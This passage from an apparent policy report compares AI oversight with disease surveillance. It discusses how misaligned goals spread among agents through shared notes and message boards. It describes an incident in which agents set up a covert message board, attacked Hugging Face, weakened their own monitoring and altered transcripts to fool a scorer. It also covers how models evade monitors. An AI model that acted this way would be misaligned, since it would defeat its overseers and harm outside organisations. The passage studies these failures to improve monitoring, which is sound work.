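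Staff time is a harder problem. In August 2026 the EU unit that enforces these rules had 36 people, according to The Next Web. If companies sent it 20,000 episodes and each took an hour to read, reading them would occupy the whole unit for about 14 weeks. This supports Gailmard and colleagues' case for a narrow list of incidents that companies must report, with software grouping the milder reports so that people read a sample of each group. The rules would also have to settle whether one fault that recurs across many deployments is one incident or many, a question Sidhu and colleagues raise. The 18,000 wiki posts could reasonably be one report, but it should give the number of posts.

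The body would also need steady funding. Under the amended EU law, the AI Office can recover its costs from a company only if it has established a breach. The routine work of receiving reports and testing monitors therefore depends on the ordinary budget, which politicians can cut in quiet years, just as they can cut funding for sewage testing. A yearly fee on large developers would be steadier, as long as a company couldn't reduce its fee by reporting less.

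User privacy limits what any such body should collect. A full transcript may contain medical questions, company secrets or other people's names, and both thieves and police would want access to a central store of them. The safeguards proposed for a sentinel network would work here too. Most reports would contain short redacted extracts, and a named investigator would read the full record, on the developer's premises, only if a serious doubt remained. A legal order would bar the developer from deleting that record. Users should know that an investigator may read their conversations, because unlike residents connected to a sewer, they can choose what to type.

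## Where AI misbehaviour differs from disease

Investigators who get every record they ask for could still misread them if they assume that AI misbehaviour follows the patterns of infection. Health agencies developed their methods for diseases that usually start with a few cases and multiply, and for pathogens that can't detect surveillance.

### Growth from a few cases, and a fault on day one

Suppose a new infection causes ten cases in its first week and the weekly number then doubles every week. Suppose also that a new AI model has a fault that causes 1,000 cases every week from its release, and that new cases of either problem stop as soon as somebody acts on it.

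| Somebody acts at the end of | Infection: total cases | AI fault: total cases |
|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Week 7 | 1,270 | 7,000 |
| Week 9 | 5,110 | 9,000 |
| Week 10 | 10,230 | 10,000 |

Acting in week 9 instead of week 10 prevents half of the infections but only a tenth of the fault's cases. Acting in week 7 instead of week 10 prevents 88% of the infections and 30% of the fault's cases. Early warning therefore helps much more against the infection, but the infection is hardest to detect in the early weeks, when detection would help most. The fault is at full strength from its first day, so a monitor is as likely to detect it then as in any later week, and waiting would not reveal an upward trend.

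A company can make the step smaller by giving a new model to only 1% of its users for the first week. The fault in the table would then cause about ten cases instead of 1,000, and a judge that catches half of all cases would have more than a 99% chance of flagging at least one. The trial works less well for rare faults, because a fault that causes ten cases a week in full use would probably cause none in the trial.

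AI misbehaviour is more like contaminated food or a defective batch of medicine than an epidemic. In 2012 a Massachusetts pharmacy shipped steroid injections that contained a fungus, and about 14,000 patients received them. A Tennessee doctor reported one unusual case of meningitis on September 18, and the pharmacy recalled three batches eight days later. More than 750 patients became ill and more than 60 died. Investigators needed to find out what the patients had received rather than trace their contacts. Clinics had lists of patients who had received the injections, so health workers could contact them and treat infections early.

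An AI company can do the same if it records the model version, tools and standing instructions of each session. After one serious case, it can look up the other sessions with the same combination and warn their users. It should also check the rate per session before it treats a rising number of cases as an epidemic, because growing use also raises the count.

### How misalignment could spread

The comparison with a defective batch fails if one AI session can pass its misbehaviour to another. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* argues that this could happen even with a model that passed its tests honestly. During real use, one session might meet a rare situation that the tests didn't include, such as an unusually ambitious task, and adopt a long-term goal that its developer doesn't want. It would then have a reason to recruit other sessions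 to help pursue that goal. It might leave its ideas in shared code or on the internet, or change the memory files and instructions that other sessions read. If future models keep learning while in use, training could spread the goal further.

Redwood Research considers this a more plausible near-term danger than a model that hides bad goals from the start, because a model that acquires its goals later has nothing to hide when testers examine it. But Redwood judged it quite unlikely with the models it was discussing, which were too unreliable and too poor at stealth and long-term planning. Its real-world example is Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which for a time called itself "MechaHitler" on X. An odd trait did spread during deployment, but it was conspicuous, and there is no sign that Grok was planning anything.

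Of the company risk reports that Redwood Research reviewed, only Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos model discussed this kind of spread. Anthropic based its reassurance partly on the model being weak at long, stealthy plans. Redwood Research largely agreed, but expects that weakness to disappear soon.

Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, adapt a standard epidemic model to agents. In its simplest form, the average number of sessions that one misbehaving session converts is:

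R = d × q

Here d is the average number of other sessions a bad session reaches before it recovers or somebody stops it, and q is the chance that a session it reaches takes up the behaviour. If d is 5 and q is 10%, R is 0.5, and one bad session leads to an average of two bad sessions, counting itself (1 / (1 − 0.5)). If q rises to 30%, R is 1.5, and the behaviour can keep spreading until it runs out of sessions to reach.

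In a chat service where every conversation starts blank, d is close to zero, so no epidemic is possible however easily the model is influenced. Epidemic models start to apply when sessions can write content that other sessions read, and those sessions act on it and pass it on faster than anyone removes it. Wu and colleagues examined 14 public set-ups for testing agents and found that supposedly separate runs could exchange information in some of them.

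Wu and colleagues also measured something close to q. Four models attempted 20 tasks and took a prohibited action in 0–5% of them. When the models resumed a task from a planted history in which an agent was about to take that action, they took it in 40–95%. This is a large effect, even though each model tried each task only once. But the planted history looked like work already in progress, which is probably more persuasive than a stranger's message. Wu and colleagues measured only a single handover, and they state that they did not demonstrate a self-sustaining outbreak.

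Misaligned goals may also spread between agents through saved memory. In *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, Das, Tay and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a misaligned goal that it couldn't carry out in its current session. They then started a second agent with ordinary instructions, an unrelated task and access to the first agent's saved notes. Across 11 models and 20 scenarios, the second agent carried out the goal in 58% of runs when the first agent's instructions had stated the goal, and in 18% when they had described only what the first agent cared about. The spread disappeared when the researchers removed the misaligned instructions, so these rates apply only once an agent has a misaligned goal and don't indicate how often one arises.

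Das and colleagues also found that a goal could survive 100 sessions of unrelated work before an agent acted on it. A run of sessions without misbehaviour is therefore weak evidence that the agent's notes are clean, just as a patient without symptoms can carry a dormant infection. In one comparison, an AI judge that checked each note before the agent saved it cut successful transfers from 71% to 34%. Removing the memory tool cut them to 11% rather than zero, because agents left notes in ordinary files.

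*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) reports the closest case to a full epidemic, an attack that reached 60–80% of the assistants in larger simulated workplaces through chains of up to eight handovers. People designed that attack to spread, so it shows what can pass between assistants but not what misaligned models would pass on.

### Contagion on the message board

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is the best evidence from outside an experiment. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that OpenAI's agents, meant to work separately, found a way to leave messages for one another. More than 50 agents joined this message board within hours of the first message, and about 1,200 had taken part by July 13. Around the height of the attack, 533 agents were active on the board, and over 90% of them joined the attack.

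OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists agents adopting goals from one another as one of four patterns behind the incident. One agent hesitated because it recognised it had no authority to act against an outside company, but continued when another agent told it to. Some agents read the board and refused to take part.

Much of this apparent contagion also fits a common cause. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one model, and many had tasks that were impossible as set. OpenAI started more agents on July 10 and 11, so the number on the board would have risen even if no agent had influenced another. Von Arx, Byrd and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, believe that the agents on the German wiki were a separate group. If so, the two groups started sharing messages independently of each other. OpenAI suspects that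 the habit grew out of training its agents to work in teams. On this evidence, the agents' readiness to communicate was a fault they had from the start, like a defect in a batch, and the attack then spread through the channel that this readiness created.

Early warning regains its value where agents share a channel. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, dates the agents' first posts on the German wiki to May 24. A human moderator noticed the posts and removed them on June 2. The agents made about 13,000 edits in the week from June 16, so a report to OpenAI on June 2 would have come two weeks before most of the activity.

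### When a model can respond to the monitor

Pathogens adapt to what people do to them. Antibiotics kill susceptible bacteria and leave resistant ones to multiply. Training an AI model to avoid whatever a monitor flags can have a similar effect, even if the model isn't trying to evade the monitor. The training removes the misbehaviour that the monitor recognises and may leave the rest. Many researchers therefore advise against penalising a model for what it writes in its reasoning, because it may learn to omit any mention of misbehaviour while continuing to misbehave.

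Unlike a bacterium, a model may also reason about a monitor and change its behaviour within one session. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that agents have weakened OpenAI's internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks. *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that most models favoured the most lenient monitor when they could choose.

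The Hugging Face incident suggests that models' evasion is still limited. The agents' reasoning openly described what they were doing. OpenAI calculates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but those monitors were not running on the tests. Some agents tried to alter records of their actions, though in the cases that Wijk and colleagues saw, these attempts were meant to fool the automated scorer, not people. The larger failure was therefore in monitoring coverage, which is easier to fix than a model that hides its reasoning.

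Even modest concealment can make a count unreliable. A system that misses most cases can still follow a trend, but only while the share it misses stays steady. That share changes if the model's behaviour affects which cases the monitor misses. For example, a hypothetical monitor might catch 80% of careless misbehaviour but only 5% of concealed misbehaviour.

| | Month 1 | Month 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Careless cases | 900 | 400 |
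| Concealed cases | 100 | 600 |
| Total cases | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Cases flagged | 725 | 350 |
| Sensitivity | 72.5% | 35% |

The number of flagged cases halves while the true total stays the same. If the company had measured the monitor's sensitivity with planted examples of careless misbehaviour, it would divide the 350 cases flagged in month 6 by that sensitivity, 0.8, and estimate a total of about 440, less than half the real number. A larger sample would make the company more confident in this estimate without correcting the error.

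A model may also behave better under monitoring because it expects somebody to read the session. The low count is then correct for monitored sessions but a poor guide to unmonitored ones. GPT-5.2's low measured awareness of oversight in ordinary use doesn't rule this out. A company can look for both problems by comparing its flags with evidence from outside the transcript, such as network traffic or complaints from other organisations. If flags fall but the other evidence of misbehaviour doesn't, the company should suspect concealment before it credits its training for the drop.

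### Copies that share mistakes

If two doctors in different towns report the same odd illness, the second report adds a lot of evidence because the doctors examined different patients and reached their own conclusions. Two copies of an AI model have identical weights, the numbers set during training, so if one copy misreads an instruction, the others probably will too. A single confirmed case is therefore unusually informative, but agreement between copies adds little evidence.

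The same problem affects the judges. If three judges each missed 20% of cases and their mistakes were independent, all three would miss the same case only 0.8% of the time (0.2³). But if half of each judge's misses came from a shared blind spot, all three would miss about 10% of cases, and adding more judges with that blind spot would never bring the figure below 10%.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on whether one sentence follows from another. Their votes carried about as much information as two independent votes, and the panel was not meaningfully better than its best member. Those questions are often ambiguous even for people, so the result may not hold for clear misbehaviour such as a deleted file, but it is a serious reason for caution about using panels for subtler judgements, such as whether an agent misled its user.

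Researchers disagree about how much it helps to use a judge from another company. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models made more similar mistakes when they shared a developer or base design. More accurate models also shared more mistakes, so better judges may be less independent. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same provider. A company should therefore measure the overlap in mistakes on its own cases instead of assuming that a judge from another provider will make different ones.

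*Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports that AI monitors rate the same action more favourably when it appears to be their own. This bias may affect systems like OpenAI's, in which one of the company's models reviews the work of its agents.

Wijk and colleagues had only six days at OpenAI to study about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. They could not have covered the material without AI help, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read it, although copies of that model made up about 5% of the agents in the attack. The model often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them deliberately. They spot-checked its work and disclosed this weakness.

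Planted cases can reveal a shared blind spot. They are less useful against a judge that deliberately lets real cases pass, because it could still flag the planted ones if it recognised them. Tool logs, database records and people who read random sessions protect better against such a judge.

### Replay, records and withdrawal

An AI developer can rerun a session with one thing changed, whereas epidemiologists can't reinfect the same person under slightly different conditions. After the July incident, OpenAI built a test that measures how often a model tries to compromise the systems around it during the same kind of security task. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the software and standing instructions that ordinary ChatGPT users get. This is strong evidence that the test conditions contributed, and gathering it took weeks, while a comparable medical trial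 might take years.

Old records are valuable too. OpenAI reread its training records with improved monitors and found that unauthorised communication between agents had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model mainly responsible. But records can be inaccurate or incomplete. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had slightly altered about 7% of the transcripts, and that most transcripts lacked some of the agent's activity.

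The largest advantage AI companies have over health authorities is that they can withdraw a faulty model quickly. A company can replace a model on its own servers within hours, while a vaccination campaign can take months to start, as Israel's did. But the company can't recall copies that people have downloaded, and withdrawing a model doesn't reverse what it has already done. OpenAI's guide for software developers, *Misalignment monitoring*, gives a similar warning about sessions that its monitor stops.

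A withdrawn model can also leave behind files and passwords that other models can use. Das and colleagues found that a weaker model's notes could pass a misaligned goal to a more capable model, so installing a safer model doesn't help much if it inherits the old notes. OpenAI cleared the agents' message board when it rebuilt the affected system in early July, and by July 8 agents had made another. A recall should therefore cover memory files, shared documents and passwords as well as the model.

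Withdrawing a model can make its behaviour harder to replay. OpenAI quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible for the attack, so Wijk and colleagues could not question it or run it again. OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either. Quarantine was a sensible precaution, but it prevented the experiments that could best have explained the model's behaviour. Hospitals and laboratories keep dangerous pathogens in secure rooms so that specialists can study them, and an AI company could similarly keep a faulty model on an isolated computer.

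### Indications and warning

Public health methods are weakest against events that are rare, deliberate and hidden. Intelligence agencies have long worked on such events. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), an earlier report from the think tank IST, proposes borrowing a method called indications and warning. US analysts developed it during the Cold War to anticipate missile launches and troop build-ups.

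Analysts first list indicators, the things an adversary would probably do before an attack. An indication is evidence that one of them has happened. One indication, or a combination of them, can trigger a response that officials agreed on beforehand. The AI version has seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuit of the wrong goal in new situations, and gradual drift away from intended behaviour. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues combine these with a scale of warning levels.

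| Level | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indications anywhere |
| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings on one indicator |
| 3 | Consistent patterns across different uses |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, concealment or measurable harm |
| 5 | Control has failed and harm is widespread |

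Unlike a count, this method can justify action after a single event, and it needs no baseline or number of sessions. It also combines different kinds of evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that one model in 1,000 is scheming, and that a certain sign appears in half of scheming models and 1% of the rest. A model with that sign has about a 5% chance of being a schemer. If a second, independent sign with the same rates appears, the chance rises to about 71%.

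A second indication adds much only if it is independent of the first. If one misunderstood instruction led the agent both to switch off a log and to give a false report, the second is little extra evidence. The rates are also guesses, because nobody has a set of confirmed scheming models to measure. A company can at least estimate the false alarm rate of a count, whereas a warning usually rests on an analyst's opinion of what an adversary would do. A model that knew the list of indicators could avoid them.

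Analysts can misjudge a threat even when the warning signs are plain. In autumn 1973, Israeli intelligence saw Egyptian and Syrian forces massing at the borders but still judged war unlikely, partly because Egypt had staged similar exercises before. Similarly, in late May, an OpenAI team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security problem on July 5 did not know about the board or understand its importance, and the attack on Hugging Face began days later.

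That incident also exposes a gap in the warning scale. It happened during a controlled test, which suggests level 1, but it combined several indicators and damaged another company's security, which suggests level 4. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues wrote months before the incident and took no position on the current level. Two careful analysts could defend very different levels, so the scale needs a rule for tests that affect the outside world.

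Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also acknowledge that a future model may fail in a way that no indicator describes, that the systems in question may already be in wide use by level 4, and that AI may act faster than people can respond. Agreeing on a response in advance helps with speed. Since the incident, OpenAI has expected staff who receive its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This requires staff to justify continuing the activity, an approach that suits only rare and dangerous events.

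Only some of the seven indicators need the warning system. A company can keep it for self-preservation and unauthorised acquisition of resources, and just count cases of gradual drift and false reports of finished work. Even with the warning system, analysts need counts to interpret an indication. The 1% in the example above is the rate at which harmless models show the same sign, and a company can estimate it only by recording how often the sign appears and what each investigation finds.
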